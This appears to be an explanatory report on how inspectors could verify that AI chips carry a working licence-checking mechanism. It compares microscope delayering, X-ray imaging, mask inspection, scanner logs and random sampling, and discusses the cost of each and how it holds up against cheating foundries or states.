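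On an AI chip, the method is more likely to find altered firmware than altered wiring. A licence-checking circuit of 40,000 transistors makes up 0.00005 per cent of a chip with 80 billion, and one extra gate on the enable wire would change the power use by far less than the normal variation between chips. Thummala and colleagues also note that the software must be retrained for each chip model and test program, and often for each new firmware version. The inspector would need trustworthy chips for that training and could, for example, record traces from a few dozen chips, then take those chips apart to confirm that they comply.

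### Delayering and electron microscopy

A laboratory has to take a chip apart to see its circuit. The best public test of how well this works is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They used four chips that one of them had designed earlier, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. Because they couldn't alter finished chips, they altered the layouts instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. A "red team" made ten changes at random positions in each layout, adding four logic cells and replacing six with different ones. A "blue team" then had to find the differences between each layout and its chip without knowing where they were.

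The blue team milled away the back of each chip, etched off the remaining silicon with a chemical, and photographed the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope. Software lined up the pictures with the layout and cropped an image of each cell. To find added cells, it looked for vertical connectors where the layout had only filler cells, which should contain none. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell's image with that of another cell of the same declared type.

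| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
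| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, which is few among 3.4 million cells, but on the 28 nm chip someone would have had to separate seven real changes from 360 false alarms. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck on the 28 nm chip can hide a whole row of cells, and a clean room and a microscope designed for chips should give better results.

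*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same pictures with software that compares the exact positions of the vertical connectors in each cell. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip, but rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip. The test was not blind, since the pictures and the altered layouts had been public for years.

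The study is encouraging, but a leading AI chip is much harder to check. At the speed of the 28 nm work, photographing one layer of the 800 mm² example die would take about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years. At the industrial speed assumed earlier for checking a first wafer, it would take 89 hours. A 3 nm chip also has far smaller features than a 28 nm chip, and a cheater would choose the alteration carefully, whereas the red team placed its changes at random.

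Pictures taken from the back show the cells but not most of the wiring. If someone cut the enable wire on a middle metal layer and joined it to a tie-high cell already in the approved design, every cell would still match. To find that change, the laboratory has to grind away the chip from the top and photograph each metal layer before removing it. At the industrial speed, imaging the most sensitive 10 mm² on all 60 layers would take 67 hours, not counting the grinding.

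### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through a chip, so an inspector could in principle see the wiring without removing any layers. The highest-resolution method is ptychography. A beam of X-rays illuminates overlapping spots on the chip, a detector records the pattern of X-rays scattered from each spot, and software works out what structure would produce all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture.

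Holler and colleagues used the method on a 22 nm chip and reached a resolution of 14.6 nm, according to *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition* (2022). On a 16 nm chip, they reached 18.9 nm with laminography, which rotates a tilted chip and suits flat objects. Both resolutions are close to the 14 to 28 nm gaps between wire ends in the 3 nm layouts discussed earlier, so an image at either resolution might show a cut wire as whole. These results are several years old, and newer instruments may well do better.

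The scans are also slow. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes taking images from a few thousand angles, with several hundred beam positions at each. A scan with 3,000 angles, 500 positions per angle and a tenth of a second per exposure would take 42 hours. If each scan covered a patch 50 micrometres square, the 2 mm² security block would need 800 scans, which would take almost four years.

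Scan times are falling. In *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography*, Wirtensohn, Flenner and colleagues (2026) rotated the sample continuously instead of stopping at each angle, which cut the time lost between exposures by a factor of 11. They intended the method for biological research, and it doesn't shorten the exposures themselves. Even if the whole scan became 11 times faster, one security block would still take about four months.

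Access to equipment is another limit. Imaging at the 10 nm scale needs an X-ray source so bright that it typically exists only at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, according to *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022). Commercial laboratory machines typically resolve only 300 nm to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026). That resolution is enough to show how a package is put together, but not the fine wiring inside a die.

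"Non-destructive" can also be misleading. The 2022 spectrometer paper calls its method non-destructive because researchers can repeat the measurement on the same sample, but it reports that the chip stops working during preparation. An inspector who wants to return a working chip to its owner needs a stricter definition.

### Can anyone show that a working chip complies?

Harack and colleagues argue that even a state with extensive resources probably could not prove that a leading-edge chip complies without destroying it. They say no known technique can image tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers and leave the chip intact. They add that taking dozens of chips apart would not guarantee that the others comply, because nobody can prove that two chips are identical.

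The published X-ray results support the point about imaging. Researchers have imaged the wiring of 16 and 22 nm chips without removing layers, but nothing suggests that anyone could do this for a whole 3 nm AI chip, let alone leave it working. However, the claim is about proving compliance. An inspector can often prove non-compliance without damaging the chip, for example by showing that it computes without a licence, and can then return it to its owner.

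The point about identical chips is weaker, because evidence about one chip applies to the others if the inspector knows that the same approved masks printed them all. Even without knowing this, an inspector who tests a random sample can have a very good chance of detecting large-scale cheating. Harack and colleagues accept this in a footnote, saying that random inspection might constrain a cheat who needs to alter many chips, but not one who needs only a single altered chip, for example to get inside a secure cluster and read its data. Cheats trying to evade a licence mandate would mostly be of the first kind, because one unlocked chip is of little use for training a large model.

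They also limit their claim to chips above a certain complexity. Laboratories can reliably image simple, single-layer chips with much larger features. A regulator could therefore put the licence checker on a separate, simple chip beside the AI processor and verify samples of it thoroughly. The inspector would then have to show that the AI processor can't run without the checker chip, which is a smaller version of the original problem.

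### How many chips to test

Suppose a share f of all chips is non-compliant and the inspector picks chips at random. The chance that one chip is compliant is 1 − f, and the chance that n chips in a row are compliant is (1 − f)ⁿ. The inspector wants a probability p of finding at least one bad chip, so

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ = p

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

For a 95 per cent chance of detection, n is roughly 3 divided by f. The figures below round n up to a whole chip and are for the example year's 349,200 chips, at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

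| Share non-compliant | Bad chips in the year's output | Chips to test | Value of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34,920 | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1% | 3,492 | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 349 | 2,995 | $90 million |

The sample size depends on the share of bad chips and hardly at all on how many chips the factory makes. Testing 299 chips costs a large producer very little, even if the test destroys all of them. But at 67 hours of microscope time per chip, the tests would take one microscope 2.3 years, so the inspector would need three microscopes to finish within the year.

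The formula assumes that the test never misses a bad chip. If it misses some at random, the inspector can multiply f by the detection rate. A test that caught 70 per cent of bad chips, the blue team's success rate at 28 nm, would need 427 chips instead of 299 to find a 1 per cent share. But a larger sample won't help if a bypass looks like the approved circuit under the microscope, because it will look that way in every chip.

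The formula also applies only if the inspector chooses the chips. A foundry that knew which chips it had altered would never offer one for testing, so the inspector should choose by identity number from a list the company has already committed to. Altered chips may also be clustered, since a dishonest foundry might use alternate masks for only part of its production. If it altered one whole lot out of 400, a random sample would need 1,197 chips for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. Taking one chip from every lot would guarantee including one with only 400 chips.

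The nuclear comparison gives some idea of whether states would accept the cost. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers inspections that would look for AI chips diverted to undeclared places and for tampering with chips at known sites. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost, including interruptions to data centres, would be at or below what states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation checks. The estimate assumes that the rules cover only compute-intensive AI development in data centres, and that consumer chips cannot be used to evade them. Baker also says that someone must first develop a secure and affordable way to verify a chip's hardware during an inspection. This is a big condition because the methods that reveal a chip's wiring are slow and destroy the chip.

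The number of chips to examine each year depends mainly on how many groups the inspector wants a separate answer for. Suppose there are five models of AI chip in ten countries. Testing 299 chips of each model in each country would mean testing 14,950 chips a year. A five-minute licence test on each chip would take about 1,250 hours in total, while destroying that many chips would cost about $450 million. It would make more sense to take the destructive samples at the factory, where sampling all five models would take only 1,495 chips, and use the quick tests in the data centres.

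### What only a finished chip can reveal

Four kinds of change do not show up in the design file or on the masks. Few published studies test ways to find them in AI chips, so the checks below come mostly from ordinary practice.

Fuses are the easiest part of a chip to alter. Manufacturers commonly blow a fuse to disable a chip's test mode before selling it, so a factory could leave the test mode open on some chips by skipping this step. The inspector should try to enter the test mode on a sample of chips and compare each chip's fuse values with an approved list. A mandate would have to require a way of reading those values, because a properly locked chip may block access to them. An owner might also be able to blow more fuses after the test. If the chip has fuses that patch its read-only memory, the approved settings should include one that permanently blocks further changes.

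Firmware can change even after the sale. A chip with the approved read-only memory should refuse firmware without a valid signature, and the inspector can test this by trying to load an altered copy. The inspector should also try an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw, because if the chip accepts it, anyone with a copy could load it and exploit the flaw. Testing a sample shows only which firmware was loaded that day. Regular remote attestation can check the firmware after that, as long as nobody has copied the attestation keys.

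Process changes are harder to find. The masks determine where each feature goes, but machine settings determine how long a layer is etched and how much dopant, the atoms of other elements that make transistors work, the factory adds to the silicon. The rest of the chip would have to survive the new setting, as with a change of exposure dose, so this could work only if the approved design contained a marginal connection. Measuring leakage current and switching speed on many chips may reveal the altered setting, although Thummala and colleagues warn that normal variation and ageing blur such measurements. Delayering would show a broken connection directly, but ordinary microscope pictures may not show a change in dopants.

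A packaging firm could also fit the wrong die. A chip with 12 logic dies might contain 11 approved ones and one from undeclared production or from an older stepping with a known bypass. The inspector can check every die's identity number against the foundry's records. A laboratory X-ray machine can count the dies and measure their size and position without opening the package. Neither check would catch a die of the right size with a copied number, so the inspector still has to open some packages. The inspector should choose those packages after the packaging firm has sealed them, because a firm that knew in advance which ones would be opened could put only approved dies in them.

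## Dividing the effort between masks and finished chips

A mandate needs checks on both masks and finished chips, because masks don't show a chip's fuses, firmware or packaging, and tests on finished chips find design faults too late to fix cheaply. The best division of effort depends on how a company might cheat, how early each check would reveal it, and how much each check costs.

### Six ways to make a non-compliant chip

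The costs in this table use the example chip and the assumptions of earlier sections.

| Route | Checks before and during production | Checks on finished chips | Earliest detection | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mechanism | Comparison of the layout with the reference design | Licence test | Before mask-making | One design review, or a new $30 million mask set if the inspector finds the fault later |
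| Mechanism not connected to the cores | Connection test on the netlist | Licence test, unless the bypass needs a secret trigger | Before mask-making | Expert time for the proofs |
| Alternate masks | Mask readers at the scanners, wafer counts | Microscope images of sampled dies | During printing | 67 microscope hours for each die |
| Unapproved revision | Hash comparison if the designer submits the new file, mask readers if not | Microscope images of sampled dies | Before mask-making, or during printing | 42 machine hours for six new masks |
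| Fuse or firmware change | Only the boot code in the read-only memory | Fuse readings, test-mode attempts, attestation | After packaging | Minutes for each chip |
| Wrong die in the package | None | Identity numbers, X-rays, opened packages | After packaging | $30,000 for each package opened |

The early check is cheaper for finding an unconnected mechanism, and it is also more reliable, because a bypass with a secret trigger would pass the licence test. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* notes that careful analysis of the netlist or layout can reveal malicious circuits added at the design stage, but that those added during fabrication are much harder to find.

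Firmware is checked mostly on finished chips, but those checks depend on an earlier check of the masks. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that firmware can end up attesting to itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes. They suggest that inspectors may need to delayer and scan the memory that stores it. In the example chip, the masks fix the first code that runs, so the inspector can read that code from the approved layout without a microscope. If that code hashes the firmware before starting it, the firmware has no chance to falsify the hash.

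With a limited budget, Dorschel and colleagues would start with authenticated submission of layout files, strict access controls and traceable change logs. They would also choose cell libraries and design settings that rule out the cell swaps a microscope could easily miss, an inexpensive one-time step for the designer. Electrical tests would be routine, and microscope inspection, which costs far more, would catch swapped cells whatever their trigger. This order suits an honest designer worried about a dishonest foundry. Under a mandate, the designer may be the one cheating, and authentication would prove only that the bad file came from the designer, so the inspector has to review the design before relying on any of the other controls.

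### A plan for a million chips

Suppose a foundry uses one approved set of 80 masks to make a million single-die AI chips in a year, and each wafer yields 60 working dies. (The 800 mm² example die gave only 36 per wafer, so this chip must be smaller or have a better yield.) The foundry has to process about 16,700 wafers, or 667 lots of 25.

If a cheat swaps masks only for whole lots, one die from each lot, 667 in all, is certain to include an altered one.

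If the cheat can swap masks wafer by wafer, certainty requires one die from each of the 16,700 wafers. The difference in cost is large:

| | One die per lot | One die per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 667 | About 16,700 |
| Value at $30,000 a chip | $20 million | $500 million |
| Microscopes running all year | 5 | 128 |

The microscope figures assume 67 hours for the most sensitive 10 mm² on 60 layers and exclude grinding time. An altered mask changes every die it prints, including those that later fail their tests. The laboratory can therefore avoid most of the loss of working chips by imaging rejected dies, as long as the inspector chooses them and occasionally takes a working one.

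Sampling is much less efficient without lot or wafer records. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on protecting chips against hidden circuits, calculates that if 50 chips in a batch of 100,000 contain such circuits, a buyer would have to destroy 8 per cent of the batch, or 8,000 chips, for a 99 per cent chance of finding an altered chip. At 60 dies a wafer, the batch would come from about 1,670 wafers. If all 50 altered chips came from one wafer, and the cheat had altered every die on it, the buyer would need only one die from each wafer, about a fifth as many chips.

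#### How much cheating matters

The inspector may not need to find every altered wafer, since each one gives a cheat only 60 chips. Baker and colleagues focus on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, because rules at that scale can cover frontier AI without intruding on smaller projects. The inspector could therefore take one die from a randomly chosen wafer in each lot and accept some risk of missing a small fraud. The figures below assume that the microscope never misses a bypass and that the cheat never alters more than one wafer per lot, which is the hardest pattern to detect.

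| Unlocked chips | Altered wafers | Chance that 667 dies include an altered one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 167 | 99.9% |

A sample of 667 dies will almost certainly catch a cheat who needs 10,000 chips, even one who swaps masks wafer by wafer. The chance of detection is still about 99 per cent if the microscope misses three bypasses in ten. Sampling every wafer would make sense only if a regulator cared about cheating that involved just dozens of chips.

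#### Using scanner logs to choose the dies

Scanner logs can show when checking one die per lot is enough. To print a single wafer with a different mask, the foundry has to take the approved mask out of use, load the other one and then change back. If the foundry normally loads each mask once per lot, the inspector's readers should record 53,360 loadings in the year (667 lots times 80 masks). If they record only one loading for each layer of a lot, the same mask printed that layer on all 25 wafers, and one die represents the whole lot. Scanners may hold more than one mask, so the readers have to record masks leaving as well as entering.

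If a lot had an extra loading, a gap in the camera record, an unexplained reprint or a trip to another site, the inspector would take a die from every wafer in it. If 33 lots, or 5 per cent, had such a problem, they would contribute 825 dies and the other 634 lots one each, or 1,459 in total. When a log records an extra loading at one metal layer, the laboratory can start with that layer and the connector layers above and below, which takes about three and a half hours a die instead of 67. If the problems in all 33 lots could be traced to a single metal layer in this way, the whole sample would still take only about five microscopes for a year.

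Inspecting the sampled dies also tests the logs. A foundry could put a copied barcode on an alternate mask and print an entire lot from it without creating any discrepancy in the logs, but a die sampled from that lot would have the wrong wiring.

The full plan for the year looks like this:

| Step | Quantity | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the approved masks | 80 masks, plus replacements | 15 days on one machine for the first set |
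| Record masks at the scanners | 53,360 loadings | Automatic, with spot checks of the plates |
| Run the licence test | All 1,000,000 chips | 10 test stations for a year |
| Image dies from the factory | 1,459 dies | About 5 microscopes for a year |
| Open finished packages and image the dies | 299 packages | $9 million of chips and 2.3 microscopes for a year |

The last step gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a wrong die if 1 per cent of packages contain one. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made* describes an academic scheme that could make it harder to substitute dies. Each company in the supply chain signs the die's identity number when it passes the die on, so a packaging firm would have to account for every die it received.

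The plan follows the same logic as the tiered testing that Thummala and colleagues recommend for military electronics, where most devices get quick automated screening and a few go on to expensive forensic tests. The licence test is the quick screen here, but the factory dies should come from every lot even if no chip has failed that test, because a chip with a hidden bypass would pass it.

### Comparing sampled dies with the approved layout

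A microscope picture of a chip is useful only if the laboratory knows what it should show. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* points out that a buyer who doesn't trust the foundry has no known-good chip for comparison. Without an approved layout, the laboratory would have to photograph the whole chip, reconstruct the netlist from the pictures, and then work out what billions of unnamed gates do. Baker and colleagues list a closely related task, checking whether a scanned layout matches the designer's source code, among the open research problems that had received little or no work by early 2025.

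Approving the design before fabrication removes most of this work, because the inspector has already matched the layout to the code. The laboratory then only has to check whether the metal in a given square millimetre matches the shapes in the approved file.

The hash tree also limits how much of the design the laboratory has to see. Ten square millimetres on each of 60 layers cover 600 of the example die's 48,000 windows, or 1.25 per cent. The designer can hand over those 600 windows with their hash proofs and withhold the rest.

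Petrie's scheme of thousands of security blocks could further reduce the microscope time needed for sampling. A cheat can bypass a single enable wire by altering a tiny area of the chip, but with blocks spread across the die, they would have to alter most of the blocks to get most of the chip's computing power. The laboratory could then pick one square millimetre at random after the foundry had made the chip, and would need under seven hours of microscope time per die instead of 67.

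### What the published proposals favour

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want inspectors to evaluate chip designs, check a few randomly selected chips and inspect the factories. Their position is the closest published one to the plan above. They emphasise that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not fully developed, as mask inspection can for non-destructive imaging. Checking a few chips would be enough if a manufacturer had altered every chip, but not if it had altered one lot in 667.

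Baker and colleagues put more weight on finished chips. For hardware, they suggest delayering, scanning and verifying the circuits of a random sample, "and/or" overseeing manufacturing. They class all of these options as technically ambitious. They also warn that a security module could be a decoy that the rest of the chip doesn't depend on, which the connection test checks for. Petrie concentrates on the design, with audits of the final files and the physical layout.

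Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove that a working chip is compliant. That view favours supervising manufacture, since a state couldn't settle the question once the chip was finished.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Harack co-wrote, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of defence, with neutral third parties doing the verification and the strictest checks reserved for the most critical chips. Those checks would presumably apply to a leading AI chip but not to a phone processor made on the same process.

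*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) lists attacks that can't be patched once a chip is in use, including malicious licensed blocks, changes to a chip's dopants and the substitution of dies in a package. These three attacks are a good reason to combine the checks. Design review is the best defence against a malicious licensed block, and only an examination of the package would find a substituted die. A dopant change can escape the microscope, but if it altered which areas receive dopants, the inspector would see the new pattern on a mask.

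Most of these authors are considering agreements between rival states, and their priorities might differ for a domestic law with a cooperative manufacturer.

### The secrecy objection

Both checks expose trade secrets. States fear revealing weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear giving competitors the insights behind their advantage, according to an article in Lawfare. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the group behind Harack and colleagues' report, argues that a scheme that is reasonable for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. A foundry would surely treat its process models more like the formula than like traffic data.

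However, the two checks expose different information. Mask inspection reveals the layout and the foundry's corrections, which contain information about its process. Delayering reveals the wiring, but any competitor who buys the chip can delayer it too. Sampling finished chips therefore gives away fewer of the foundry's secrets than mask inspection does, at least once the chip is on sale. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, which may limit the harm from deliberate disclosure. Disclosure could still do some harm, because a theft by one state doesn't give the secrets to every competitor.

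Another reply relies on cryptography. Lawfare describes privacy-preserving methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and give another party a verifiable result. The foundry could run the inspector's comparison this way and release only "match" or "no match". *BlindMarket* (2026) proposes a partial version of this for licensed blocks, in which a chip designer can verify a supplier's block before buying it, without a trusted third party. An inspector might use something similar for the security block. The connection test would be much harder to run privately, since it involves gates all over the chip. The approach is also circular, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, because privacy-preserving software is secure only on hardware that the inspector already has some other reason to trust.

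#### Schemes that don't need trusted chips

The most radical reply is to stop relying on the AI chips at all. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, proposes a system that operators could add to existing data centres. Cankaya and colleagues design one part of it, a gateway on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. It works as follows:

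1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message. Where it needs random numbers, the operator and the inspector generate them jointly, so neither can choose them.
2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the inspector only the hashes. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends.
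4. Later, the inspector can pick any hash and require the operator to supply the data behind it to a secure facility, which reruns the computation without showing the data to the inspector.

This design does not need a processor that both sides trust, so nobody has to inspect masks or open chips. But Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested it on real hardware, and it assumes that guards can stop every other way of getting information out. In their worst case, a cluster of 200,000 processors could still leak about 40 megabits a second hidden in its AI models' answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

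The gateway scheme also covers only data centres that the inspector knows about. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of the working paper, objected that the scheme needs "at minimum, mutually trusted chip tracking", because a government and its companies could build data centres in secret. The author agreed and called this an important problem outside the proposal's scope. The wafer counts, scanner logs and die identity numbers from earlier sections track chips from the start. A regime built on gateways could therefore stop inspecting mask patterns but would still need chip tracking. It also couldn't replace a licence check meant to stop smuggled chips from working, since nobody would install a gateway around them.

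### How far to trust the foundry

If the foundry is honest and cooperative, the likely cheat is a designer or a customer, as with the order that put TSMC dies in Huawei processors. The inspector should then spend most of the effort on the layout file. The foundry can run the mask inspection with the inspector's data, and its logs are good evidence of which masks it used. Inspecting a few hundred finished chips would be enough, mainly to check fuses, firmware and packaging.

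Some of these records would also be useful to chip companies. *Silicon Provenance* (2026), from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, reports a talk in which Prabhu Jayanna of AMD called for structured evidence of where a device came from, how it was made and whether it had been altered since. A foundry that already gave its customers such evidence would have less reason to refuse it to an inspector.

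Employees may be disloyal even if the owner is honest. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, the researcher Hicks warns that moving production to the United States would not remove this risk, because "there are spies, and there are ways to leverage people". The money would also tempt them, since one altered lot in the million-chip plan would yield 1,500 chips, worth $45 million at $30,000 each.

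Each employee controls only part of the process, and inspectors can use this. An operator can load the wrong mask but probably can't make one, and a mask engineer can alter a pattern but may not control which lots use it. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, recommends considering each threat together with the stage at which someone could carry it out. For masks, this means putting independent readers and seals at the handovers, so that one person's false record conflicts with someone else's.

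Sampling matters much more in this case. The inspector should take a die from each of the 667 lots, because a random sample could easily miss a single altered lot. The owner should want this too, because the altered chips would damage its business.

Baker and colleagues consider agreements in which a government could direct the chip's designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the users to deceive the inspector together. Most commercial security methods assume that at least one of these parties is honest. If all of them collude, inspectors can rely only on what they control themselves: the readers at the scanners, the seals, the data in the mask inspection machine and the choice of dies. But an agreement between states could give inspectors unusual powers, such as factory visits.

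Even perfect sampling misses lots that the state doesn't declare. If the state declares 667 lots and secretly makes 50 more, no die from the extra lots will reach the laboratory, and testing chips in declared data centres won't help if the unlocked chips go elsewhere. The inspector should move effort from imaging to checking the accounts of mask blanks, scanner time and wafers.

People are the other source of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, but say that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A government can threaten engineers in ways that a company can't. A government may also trust a neutral inspection body more than a rival's officials, but a neutral body lacks the rival's intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues mention one compromise, in which a national verification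 office hires citizens of other countries to do the interviews.

Approving masks is still worth the effort against such a state, because otherwise the state could put a bypass in the main design and produce hundreds of thousands of unlocked chips on its ordinary production line. To get around mask approval, it would need a hidden stream of masks and wafers, and inspectors can look for the scanner hours, blank plates and staff that this stream uses.
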